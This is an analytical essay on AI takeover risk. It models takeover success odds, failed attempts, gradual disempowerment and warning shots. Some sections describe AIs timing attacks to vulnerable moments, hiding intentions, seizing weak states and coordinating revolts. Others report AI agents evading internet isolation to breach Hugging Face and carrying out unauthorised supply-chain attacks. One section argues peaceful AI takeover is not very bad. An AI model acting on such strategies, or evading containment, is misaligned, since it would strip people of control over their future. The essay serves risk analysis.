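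Combining methods might be easier than relying on one. For example, a less lethal disease might be enough if nuclear weapons destroyed the places where people survived. But the team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it had that goal, gained control of the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept itself running after the people who maintained it were dead.

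*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an advanced AI needn't restrict itself to these three methods. This is true, though one reader fairly asked for an example of a fourth. The reply's more important objection is that people who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that had gained control of humanity could decide later whether to keep people alive, and it could take as long as it liked.

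The comparison makes conquest look a bit too easy. The German army had already invaded, and the Dutch regained their freedom five years later. If humans took back control from an AI after five years, the attempt would count as a failed takeover. But foreign armies liberated the Dutch, and people might have no such help after losing control of the whole world.

A takeover also avoids two of the requirements that RAND identified. The AI doesn't have to want human extinction, and it can have living people maintain its power stations and data centres. It would still need to deceive people or overcome their resistance, and to have some control over the physical world. In a separate paper, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, but adds that properly applying existing security practices could reduce the danger.

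RAND's findings are good evidence that killing everyone would be very difficult. They are much weaker evidence that a takeover would be difficult, since an AI could end human control with most people still alive.

### What tests of current models measure

Current AI systems don't appear capable of taking over. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the judgement that they still lack the abilities needed for a loss of control. It also says there is growing evidence of the abilities an AI would use to undermine human control. This evidence concerns separate skills and doesn't show whether an AI could combine them into a successful takeover.

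"Loss of control" covers more than an AI takeover. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) explains that the International AI Safety Report's definition includes both cases in which people could never regain control and cases in which they could, but at extreme cost. Only the first kind could be takeovers. The Singapore statement also counts cases in which people passively hand over control, without any AI trying to seize it.

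One of the skills is self-replication. An AI that could copy itself onto other computers would be harder to shut down. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from a test called RepliBench for the five best-performing models in the third quarter of 2025. The models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble copying themselves onto the computers and keeping their access. These results are about a year old, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* says that self-replication skills were increasing fast.

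The UK AI Security Institute ran these tests in controlled, simplified settings. It warns that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean a model could replicate itself in reality, or that it would try to without being told.

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services in order to reach the people who rely on them. The result is a reason to expect more attempts at such attacks. It doesn't establish how many would work against real organisations, and even a successful break-in would fall far short of taking over the world.

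Even accurate scores for each skill wouldn't be enough to calculate the success probability. Suppose, as an illustration, that a plan has four necessary steps and an AI has an 80% chance of completing each. If it gets one try at each step, the plan has a 41% chance of working. Now suppose that one of the steps has only a 20% chance of working. If the AI can try that step five times without anyone noticing, its chance of getting past it is

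$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%.$$

If the first failure alerts the defenders and they stop the AI, the chance stays at 20%. The AI's skill is the same in both cases, but the consequences of a mistake differ. A test without realistic defenders can't measure that difference. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that our ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with AI's abilities, which would give an AI more chances to try again.

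Models may also behave differently when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says they are increasingly likely to recognise some tests as tests. It adds that failing to find a danger doesn't mean the danger is low, especially if the testers had little access or time.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews this kind of research and concludes that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This means that the evidence for it has serious limitations, not that loss of control is unlikely. Many of the warning signs come from artificial settings, and the dangerous behaviour that theory predicts might appear only in more capable systems.

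"Weakly plausible" describes loss of control as a whole, so we can't use it as the probability that a takeover attempt would succeed. The doubt might be partly about whether AIs would seek power and partly about whether they would get it. RAND's team separated the two questions, but they studied extinction and were sceptical of numerical forecasts. The 40% in Carlsmith's 2021 report is closer to a success probability, but it isn't an estimate for one attempt.

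### A hundred attempts at 1%

If AIs make 100 independent attempts and each has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

After 69 attempts, a success is already more likely than not.

But the attempts might all fail for the same reason. For example, perhaps no AI can defend its data centres against a determined army, whatever else it does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that we live in a world where each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and a 90% chance that we live in a world where no attempt can succeed. The average chance for a single attempt is still 1%. The chance that at least one of 100 succeeds, however, is

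$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.9^{100}) \approx 10\%.$$

If the world is vulnerable, at least one of 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed. Even a million attempts will fail if it isn't, so the chance that any attempt succeeds can't exceed the 10% chance that the world is vulnerable.

Less extreme uncertainty has a smaller effect. Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, and that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 2%. The average is again 1%.

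| What we believe about each attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1% chance for certain | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| The same unknown chance between 0% and 2% | 1% | 9.4% | 57% | 95% |
| A 10% chance that the world is vulnerable | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |

Two people can therefore agree that the next attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding but disagree greatly about the long run, because they differ on how likely it is that any attempt could ever succeed. Some uncertainties would affect nearly every attempt, such as whether attack is easier than defence in cyberspace, and others would affect only one, such as whether a particular guard notices something strange. With both kinds of uncertainty, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would probably be between 10% and 63%.

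This assumes that AIs would make 100 attempts with such poor odds. An AI with a break-even probability above 1% wouldn't try, unless it overestimated its chances. Carlsmith suggests that ordinary training might leave AIs uninterested in a 1% chance of taking over the world if it required a lot of lying, stealing and murder. The totals in the table are most relevant to AIs that have little to lose or that overestimate their chances.

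### When the odds change between attempts

The chance of success is unlikely to stay the same from one attempt to the next. If $p_1$ is the chance for the first attempt, $p_2$ the chance for the second if the first fails, and so on, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

Suppose the first takeover attempt has a 1% chance of success. If improving defences halve that chance with each new attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds stays below 2%, however many attempts follow. If the chance instead doubles each time, because each new AI is much more capable than the last, the overall chance passes 50% on the sixth attempt. If it stays at 1% per attempt, the overall chance after six attempts is only about 6%.

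Better AI doesn't have to make takeover easier, since defenders can use it too. Defences can also improve after something goes wrong. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how the institute tightened its controls on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring after agents acted against real people during a test.

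The improvements may not come at the same time. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of taking over successfully in the month after it appears, until defenders catch up, and a 1% chance in each of the other eleven months of the year. An attempt in a randomly chosen month has about a 2.6% chance of success. But an AI that can recognise the vulnerable month and wait for it has a 20% chance. If the AIs that try are good at choosing their moment, anyone who judges by the average level of security will underestimate how dangerous their attempts are.

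Carlsmith points out that a war or natural disaster might give many AIs a better chance at once, and that a visible takeover attempt by one AI could do the same. Other AIs might join in because they expect a share of the gains, or because they expect people to tighten security if the attempt fails.

For example, suppose that three AIs each have a 5% chance of taking over. One is willing to try at those odds, while the other two would need at least 15%. If only the first tries, the total risk is 5%. But if its attempt causes enough disorder to raise the others' chances to 20% each, they will try as well, even if the first AI fails. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

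$$1 - 0.95 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 39\%.$$

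## How bad is a takeover that fails or succeeds only in part?

An AI that fails to take over may have done nothing worse than copy itself to an outside server, or it may have released a pandemic. Other attempts may partly succeed. The table ranks five outcomes by how much control people permanently lose.

| Outcome | What the AI holds | What humans keep | Can people recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt that people stop early | Nothing | Control, and nearly everyone's lives | Yes, within days or months |
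| A failure that causes mass deaths | Nothing that lasts | Control of a badly damaged world | Probably, over years or decades |
| A lasting partial takeover | Some territory, institutions or resources | Control everywhere else | Only by removing the AI, perhaps at great cost |
| A stalemate or settlement | Enough power that humans can't defeat it | The share they can defend or have agreed on | Not to sole control, unless the balance of power shifts |
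| A full takeover | Control of humanity's future | Whatever the AI allows | No, by definition |

A partial takeover and a stalemate can look alike because both leave AI systems in control of something. After a partial takeover, humans are still the stronger side, even if they are unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to remove the AI. In a stalemate, neither side can defeat the other, so people everywhere have to take the AI's goals into account.

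If the two sides then agree on terms, as in the bargaining model, how bad the result is depends on those terms. People keep a great deal if the AI settles for 8% of the world's resources, but humanity could lose almost all of its long-term potential if the AI gets everything beyond the Earth.

### Guerrilla war, civil war and an AI state

Goldstein describes how AIs might come to control part of the world but not all of it. To fight a war, they would need some way of making decisions together. They might begin with labor strikes at companies that use AI workers. Later they could vote online, pool money for research that helps them all, and set up police forces to protect AIs from people and from rogue AIs. If they taxed each other to fund these forces, they might grow strong enough to resist a small country.

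AIs could also fight a guerrilla war without a government of their own. Even if they coordinated badly, they might still disrupt a human government. They might not hold anything permanently, and people would stay in control while the damage continued.

Goldstein also considers civil wars in which AIs and humans are like two ethnic groups in one country. He thinks the most likely background is that humans systematically enslave AIs, which would give the AIs a strong reason to revolt. Most wars are civil wars, and they cause most war deaths. Countries with weak political institutions are especially prone to them. If AIs won in such a country, they could turn it into an AI state, which might later go to war with human states.

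An AI with poor odds against the whole world might have good odds against one weak government. Suppose it has a 2% chance of taking over the world and a 40% chance of taking over a small country, and that the country is worth a tenth as much to it as the world. The smaller attempt is worth twice as much to it on average ($0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$, compared with 0.02) and is less likely to fail.

A small AI state could grow more powerful by using its territory to build data centres and develop better AI. Human states that saw this happening would have a reason to attack it early. But the AI state would probably have to buy advanced chips from abroad, and human states could refuse to sell them. Goldstein presents all this as possible, not as a forecast.

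An AI state could also come about peacefully. Goldstein suggests that humans might set one up, with democratic rules, to make war less likely. Humans would then have agreed to a state that the AIs might otherwise have fought for.

### Could a failed takeover be an existential catastrophe?

A failed takeover leaves humans in control, so it is an existential catastrophe only if it permanently ruins their future. It is unlikely to do this by causing extinction, because RAND's team found that killing everyone would be very difficult even for an AI that was trying to.

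It seems more plausible that society would collapse and never recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a collapse that begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets, people riot, and disinformation makes it harder for governments to restore order. Errors in AI systems then spread through healthcare and communication networks. The scenario is a thought experiment, though research on how failures spread through networks supports parts of it.

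The cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario isn't a takeover attempt, and it is conjecture that an attempt would set off the same sequence of events. An AI trying to slow down its opponents might well cut off their electricity. But the society in the scenario is already fragile before the attack, and a healthier one might recover from the same blackouts.

In her scenario, regional conflicts then grow into larger wars between states while governments struggle with crises at home, because some states are desperate and others see an opportunity. A takeover attempt might lead to war more directly if a country mistook the AI's attack for a rival's, but this is also conjecture. Even a terrible war would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never rebuild.

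A government might also take emergency powers to defeat an AI and never give them up. Kulveit and colleagues explain why a repressive government with advanced AI could be unusually hard to remove. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their police and armies, and those people could refuse orders or let the government fall. AI could replace them and help the government detect and suppress unrest before it spread.

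Kulveit and colleagues don't connect this to a failed takeover, so that link is conjecture too. One reason to doubt it is that a government that had just put down an AI rebellion might not want to hand its army over to AIs. The government would then still depend on people, who might eventually remove it from power.

None of these routes looks likely, but they matter more as success becomes less likely. Let $s$ be the success probability, $c_S$ the chance that a success is an existential catastrophe, and $c_F$ the chance that a failure is one. The risk from one attempt is then

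$$s\,c_S + (1-s)\,c_F.$$

The table uses Carlsmith's 95% for $c_S$ and an invented 1% for $c_F$.

| Success probability | Risk from success | Risk from failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 4.75% | 0.95% |
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.99% |

If a takeover attempt has an even chance of success, one can more or less ignore what happens when it fails. If it has a 1% chance, failed attempts account for about half of the risk. Reducing the chance of success from 1% to zero would then remove only about half of the risk, unless it also stopped AIs from trying.

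### How many people would die?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would on average kill about half of the people alive. He thinks there is about a 25% chance that it would kill everyone.

His largest worry is that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would eventually kill them as a by-product of its industrial growth, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart for materials. But keeping people alive would probably delay this growth by less than a month. He thinks the delay would deprive the AI of less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually use, so it might spare people even if it cared about them only very slightly.

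Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to spare people at 85%. It might have picked one up in training, or someone else, such as aliens it met later, might give it something in return for keeping people alive. He gives about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. For example, the AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, or it might be in an industrial race with other AIs. That leaves roughly a 70% chance ($0.85 \times 0.8 = 0.68$) that the AI has a slight motive and that it is enough. After some adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial growth causes extinction at 15%.

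To this he adds about 5% for extinction during the takeover itself and about 4% for an AI that actively wants to kill people or do something equally bad to them. In the worlds where humanity survives, he expects around 35% of people to die. The average is therefore about

$$25\% + 0.75 \times 35\% \approx 51\%.$$

Greenblatt calls his notes very speculative, and the 25% estimate for extinction depends heavily on the 85%. One commenter thought there was at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would care about people even a little. He argued that developers who could get an AI to care about people in the right way would probably also have prevented the takeover. If the commenter is right, extinction is much more likely than 25%.

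Greenblatt also expects weaker AIs to kill more people while taking over. A very powerful AI might win with hardly any killing, whereas a weaker one might need mass deaths to have a good chance of winning or to stay in power afterwards. Killing could also hurt its chances, for instance if it needed human allies for a while. Still, if takeovers are difficult, the successful ones may kill more people than a superintelligence's easy takeover would.

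Failed attempts might kill many people too. Greenblatt thinks this is more likely if there are many rogue AIs, since at least one of them might benefit from a pandemic. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt has a 1% chance of success, and that one failure in twenty causes a pandemic that kills a fifth of humanity. With eight billion people alive and his 50% for successful takeovers, the expected deaths are

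- from success, $0.01 \times 4$ billion, or 40 million;
- from failure, $0.99 \times 0.05 \times 1.6$ billion, or about 79 million.

In this example failures cause twice as many expected deaths as successes, even though 95% of them kill nobody.

Greenblatt thinks that, on most views, people's priorities should change little whether a successful takeover would kill 25% of people or 90%, or whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 90%, because humans would lose power in any case and the long-term future would probably be much worse. This is convincing for someone who cares mostly about the long-term future. The gap between 25% and 90% is more than five billion lives, which matters more to someone who cares mostly about people alive today, but preventing a takeover would still be a high priority for them at either figure.

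### Losing control without a takeover attempt

Unlike the outcomes discussed so far, the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require an AI to try to take over. They argue that the economy, governments and culture serve people fairly well largely because these systems can't function without people. They think this dependence may matter more than voting and boycotts, which also help.

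Companies sell people coffee because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, much of that money stops going to workers. Firms that insist on human oversight of AI will then tend to lose business to firms that don't.

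Governments also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Countries that rely on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies might be even less responsive. In culture, ideas that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to disappear along with those people. An idea that AIs could spread among themselves could persist even if it did the same harm.

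Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that the economy, culture and the state would keep each other in check, and reply that these checks can make things worse. For example, if workers lose their wages, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then rely on the government for money at a time when it no longer needed them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

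In the milder version of the outcome, people are rich but have little influence over how civilisation develops. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think even the milder version would be an enormous loss of human potential.

The main objection is that the argument doesn't explain why *all* humans would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that humans own the world's capital. If AIs do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to these owners. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them. Most people might lose influence, but the few who run the leading countries and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep theirs. They would be few enough to coordinate, and if their AIs were well aligned, they would also have truthful advisers to warn them.

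*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans in charge. It guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. It adds that people could respond to a gradual problem as it developed, with help from AI.

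Part of the reply is that owning capital today doesn't guarantee owning what is valuable later. Beren (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that the important capital of the future may be AI systems, computing power or things we can't yet predict, and that owners of older kinds of capital may find it hard to switch. Beren expects that owning a share of everything would also be difficult.

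Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to replace leaders who refuse to hand decisions to AI with leaders who will. This is plausible if there are hundreds of competing firms and many rival states, but less so if a few dozen people could agree to stop handing decisions over. The objection therefore seems to give more reason to think that the most powerful people would keep power than that everyone else would. But if a small group kept power permanently, that could be an existential catastrophe of another kind.

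### When smaller failures add up

Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. This doesn't require a takeover attempt, but a failed one might add to the damage or trigger the collapse.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society can absorb 50 units of damage before it collapses, each AI incident does 10, and people repair 5 a year. If there is an incident every three years, people finish repairing the damage from each one before the next. If there is one every year, unrepaired damage grows by about 5 units a year, and within about ten years another 10-unit incident would cause a collapse.

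Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm MISTER" scenario describes the years before the cyberattack on the power grids. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. These problems make each other worse. For example, governments respond to unrest with more surveillance, which provokes more resistance and then still more surveillance.

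One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread around the world, but much weaker evidence that people couldn't recover from it. Most economies recovered within a few years, partly because countries could still trade and share research.

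Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would interact. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity is a reason to monitor them, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She also wants researchers to test the hypothesis in simulations, so for now it is a possible mechanism with no estimate of its likelihood.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that gradual disempowerment and the accumulative hypothesis both include plenty of feedback that makes the risks worse but none that limits them. In both accounts, society therefore slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that in reality people would notice what was happening, disagree about it and organise.

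Both accounts include some opposition. Kulveit and colleagues explain why protest might stop working, and Kasirzadeh includes riots. But Jedlička is right that opposition rarely achieves anything in either account. Even so, opposition would not necessarily make the future safe. Jedlička expects that people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI could themselves cause serious conflict, possibly before such AI exists.

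### Would a peaceful takeover be bad?

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett disagrees with the view, assumed so far, that losing control to AI is a serious loss even if nobody gets hurt. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which AIs lawfully gain most of the world's wealth and influence while humans keep their rights and live well. He doesn't count disempowerment as peaceful if AIs steal people's wealth or make the planet too hot to live on.

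Barnett borrows a comparison from Beren, who notes that landowning aristocrats dominated most societies until the Industrial Revolution and then became unimportant. Beren concludes that owning capital may not keep humans in power. Barnett points out that many individual aristocrats did well anyway, because most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense.

In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he says that peaceful takeovers are "not very bad by themselves". He imagines silicon robots that behave and feel exactly as people do. If they lawfully came to own most of the world's wealth, he sees no reason to object, just as he sees none if another group of people did. Anyone who objects to real AIs doing the same should therefore be able to name a morally relevant difference between those AIs and the robots.

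Barnett accepts that if the AIs weren't conscious, they might build a civilisation across the galaxy that was worth almost nothing, because nobody would be there to enjoy it. He thinks this is unlikely, since he expects advanced AIs to have minds at least as rich as ours.

One commenter agreed that such robots should have rights but thought this left out people's responsibility as their creators. If an oracle said that a particular group of babies would one day be extremely influential, we would have reason to raise them with extra care. Another commenter doubted that AIs would get rich lawfully. Industrial workers gained on the aristocrats by earning wages, but AIs would probably earn only enough to cover their running costs, while humans start with all the wealth.

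If people knowingly agreed to a peaceful shift of power, it wouldn't be an AI takeover, because it wouldn't go against their wishes. But a shift can be lawful without being what people want. Millions of people might each sell land or shares to AIs for a good price, and together bring about a future that most of them would have voted against. They might also be unable to reverse it if the AIs later turned hostile. Barnett's definition of a peaceful shift rules out such a betrayal, but people deciding whether to allow the shift would have no guarantee against it.

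## Do failed attempts make later takeovers less likely?

A failed takeover can do some good by alerting people that an AI tried. A visible AI failure is called a warning shot if it falls short of an existential catastrophe and could lead people to take more precautions. The hopeful argument is that the first AIs to attempt a takeover will be fairly weak and so will fail, and that by the time a stronger AI considers it, people will have better defences or will have stopped building such systems.

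If failed attempts make later takeovers less likely, the overall risk is much lower, because defences that improve after every failure can keep the total chance of a takeover small however many attempts there are. But this requires weak AIs to make the first attempts, and people to understand what happened and respond in a way that also works against stronger AIs.

### Why a foolish AI might attack first

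One version of the argument is named after Leeroy Jenkins, a player in a famous video of the online game World of Warcraft. His team is carefully planning an attack on monsters when he charges in alone, and the monsters kill the whole team. An overconfident AI could similarly ruin the plans of more careful ones by alerting people too early.

The first attack comes from the AI that most overestimates its readiness, so the average AI's judgement hardly matters. Suppose an AI needs ten years of secret preparation to have a good chance of taking over. Each AI estimates this time for itself and attacks once it has prepared for that long. The estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of two years.

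| AIs planning a takeover | Average time until the first attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years |
| 3 | 8.3 years |
| 10 | 6.9 years |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years |

With a thousand AIs, the first one attacks after about a third of the time it needs. The earliest AIs would presumably also be the worst planners, and they might expect their developers to replace them soon, which would be another reason to hurry.

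The table assumes that the AIs make independent mistakes. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake, and then they would behave more like the single AI in the top row. If they were all overconfident, as existing models often are, they might still attack too early, but they would all attack at once.

The argument also depends on AI improving gradually. An AI that goes from harmless to overwhelmingly strong in a few weeks has little time to attack prematurely, although weaker AIs built before it might have done so. A very inept attack could also reassure people instead of alarming them, but that reassurance seems unlikely to last through several attacks, each more competent than the one before.

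### How an accident could lead to a ban

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research that would make it so. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would. Each of these is a layer of protection that might fail, and humanity survives if at least one holds. A failed takeover might strengthen two of the layers by making a ban more likely and by revealing weaknesses in how people monitor AI.

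Without an accident, a ban is hard to get because few people agree that AI could destroy humanity and developers have a great deal to gain by continuing. Each developer keeps much of the profit but shares the danger with everyone else. An accident could convince people that the danger is real and give rivals something obvious to agree on, such as a ban on the capability that caused it. Cappelen and colleagues find this route to a ban more promising than hoping that governments will ban powerful AI after careful reflection.

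Larger accidents are more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen. The following invented numbers show how these two effects might combine.

| Size of accident | Chance that it happens | Chance that it leads to a ban | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Very large | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |

Cappelen and colleagues think a large accident isn't enough unless an AI clearly caused it and no easy change to the system would have prevented it. Otherwise people will blame human error, or fix one feature and carry on. They think a near miss might be enough, and they also consider an accident faked by people who want a ban.

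Accidents have sometimes led people to abandon or restrict a technology, but not always. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of passenger airships, and the accident at Three Mile Island made it much harder to build nuclear reactors even though it injured nobody. But road accidents kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, and neither has led to a general ban on its causes. Cappelen and colleagues also point out that none of the accidents that held back a technology did so for a thousand years, and they are interested in whether humanity survives for a few thousand. A thirty-year ban on AI could still help if people used the time to learn how to build it safely.

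The philosopher Vredenburgh replies in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that accidents are less useful against risks that build up gradually, like the ones Kasirzadeh describes. Before the financial crisis, banks spent decades reducing their cash reserves. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its problems didn't lead to stricter rules until the whole system was fragile. If AI weakens society in a similar way, there may be no useful accident before the collapse, and regulators would have to test society's resilience directly, as central banks now stress-test banks.

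She also objects on moral grounds that a regulator who keeps safety rules loose in the hope of a helpful accident is using the victims as a means to an end. If regulators don't intend an accident, survival depends on luck, because the accident has to be bad enough to cause a ban without being an existential catastrophe itself. This is a strong objection to hoping for accidents, but a much weaker one to having a plan ready for accidents that happen despite everyone's efforts, which is closer to what Cappelen and colleagues recommend.

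### AIs that never give a warning

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write in *Will there be warning shots?* that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They think a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down at the last second, so any visible disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, doubted that weaker AIs would give a clear warning. He imagined an AI about as clever as a very clever politician, which escapes and tries to take over the world but succeeds only in North Korea. He thought this was unlikely because few AIs would be capable enough to frighten people but weak enough to fail. Such an AI would probably realise that it would fail, and wait.

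The exception he found most plausible was an AI with little to gain by waiting. It might attempt a takeover with only a 1% chance of success, get part of the way and then fail. He put the chance of something like this at about 5%. Another forum user suggested that an AI might defeat itself by accident, for instance by unplugging a computer without understanding that this would switch it off. That user put the chance of such an accidental defeat at 2–10%.

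These numbers are low partly because Kokotajlo counted only a single event that would change the minds of more than half of the governments, researchers and other relevant people who had been dismissing the risk. One commenter doubted that even COVID-19 had done this for pandemics, but expected plenty of smaller failures, such as AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting. Kokotajlo agreed that a series of minor events could convince just as many people and was much more likely, so his 5% isn't an estimate of how often AIs will fail in public.

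The same commenter saw a different problem with learning from small failures. Developers will find and correct the AIs that misbehave openly, and the misaligned AIs that remain will be the patient, deceptive ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 misaligned AIs, 80 are careless and 20 are patient. A careless AI has a 0.1% chance of taking over and a patient one has a 1% chance. If developers catch 90% of the careless AIs but only 10% of the patient ones, 8 careless and 18 patient AIs are left. The expected number of successful takeovers falls from

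$$80 \times 0.001 + 20 \times 0.01 = 0.28$$

to

$$8 \times 0.001 + 18 \times 0.01 \approx 0.19.$$

Developers have removed nearly three quarters of the misaligned AIs but only a third of the risk. They also no longer see most of the failures from which they would have learned that there was a problem.

The number of warnings we get may depend on the order in which AIs acquire certain abilities. An AI that can judge its own chances and hide its intentions long before it can take over will probably wait. An AI that is brilliant at hacking but poor at predicting how people will react might attempt a takeover it can't finish. Current models have very uneven abilities and tend to be overconfident, so AIs like them would probably make at least some clumsy attempts if they wanted to take over.

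### Warnings that people misread

A weaker AI could cause a disaster without making people worry about stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might say the real danger was the terrorist, and that they need to build better AI quickly to defend against the next pandemic. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might say a more intelligent AI would have noticed.

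Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in about 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI was ever caught lying to its creators or trying to escape. AIs have since done both in laboratory tests, and in August 2025 the two described the response as "a collective shrug". Part of the reason was that the tests were contrived and the AIs misbehaved only some of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that people will get used to such attempts, because each will be only a little more competent than the one before and so won't seem like news.

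Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of a wasted warning is COVID-19. Researchers still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that it did should have been enough to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Such work was still going on largely unhindered in August 2025. They contrast this with the response to the September 11 attacks. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq, and the attacks gave them an excuse to do it, even though Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people who want to stop the development of superintelligence should have their plans ready. The example also shows that a shock can easily produce a huge response to the wrong problem.

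People who work on AI governance have tried to identify which disasters would lead to useful limits on AI. They ask whether an event is likely, whether it would happen early enough for people to act on it, and whether it would be sudden, shocking and unexpected. They also ask whether people would recognise AI's part in it and want less AI development rather than more, and whether someone would have a workable policy ready. The table applies these criteria to five kinds of event.

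| Event | Why it might work | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic caused with AI's help | It would be sudden and horrifying | AI's role would be hard to prove, and people would want AI to help fight the disease |
| AI that greatly speeds up military targeting | Officers would see its power for themselves | Much of it is secret, it has arrived gradually, and armies want more of it |
| Armed robots used against crowds | The pictures would be frightening | People may get used to robots in stages, or blame the police and the manufacturers |
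| Software that makes drones far more effective | It might alarm national security officials | They might respond by investing in it |
| A cyberattack on power, fuel or water | It is likely, and everyone would notice | Such attacks no longer surprise people, who may want more AI for defence |

In all five cases, people are using AI for their own purposes, so it is easy to blame them instead of the technology. If an AI attempted a takeover on its own initiative and failed, it would be harder to excuse the technology or to argue that the solution was a more powerful AI. But a failed takeover might not happen at all, or might not happen early enough.

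Yudkowsky and Soares also object that even if everyone takes a warning seriously, AI developers can't trace the fault behind it as engineers can. In 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed its three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line. NASA later sent seven crews to land on the moon, and six succeeded. AI developers train their systems instead of designing each part, so when a system misbehaves, they can't find the equivalent of the damaged wire. They retrain the system until the bad behaviour is rare.

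This is a good reason to doubt that developers would learn how to give AIs the right goals. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they could improve their security, because a company can fix a vulnerability without knowing why its AI tried to exploit it. People can also stop building more powerful AIs without understanding the ones they have.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They were running with reduced safeguards for the test, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not released.

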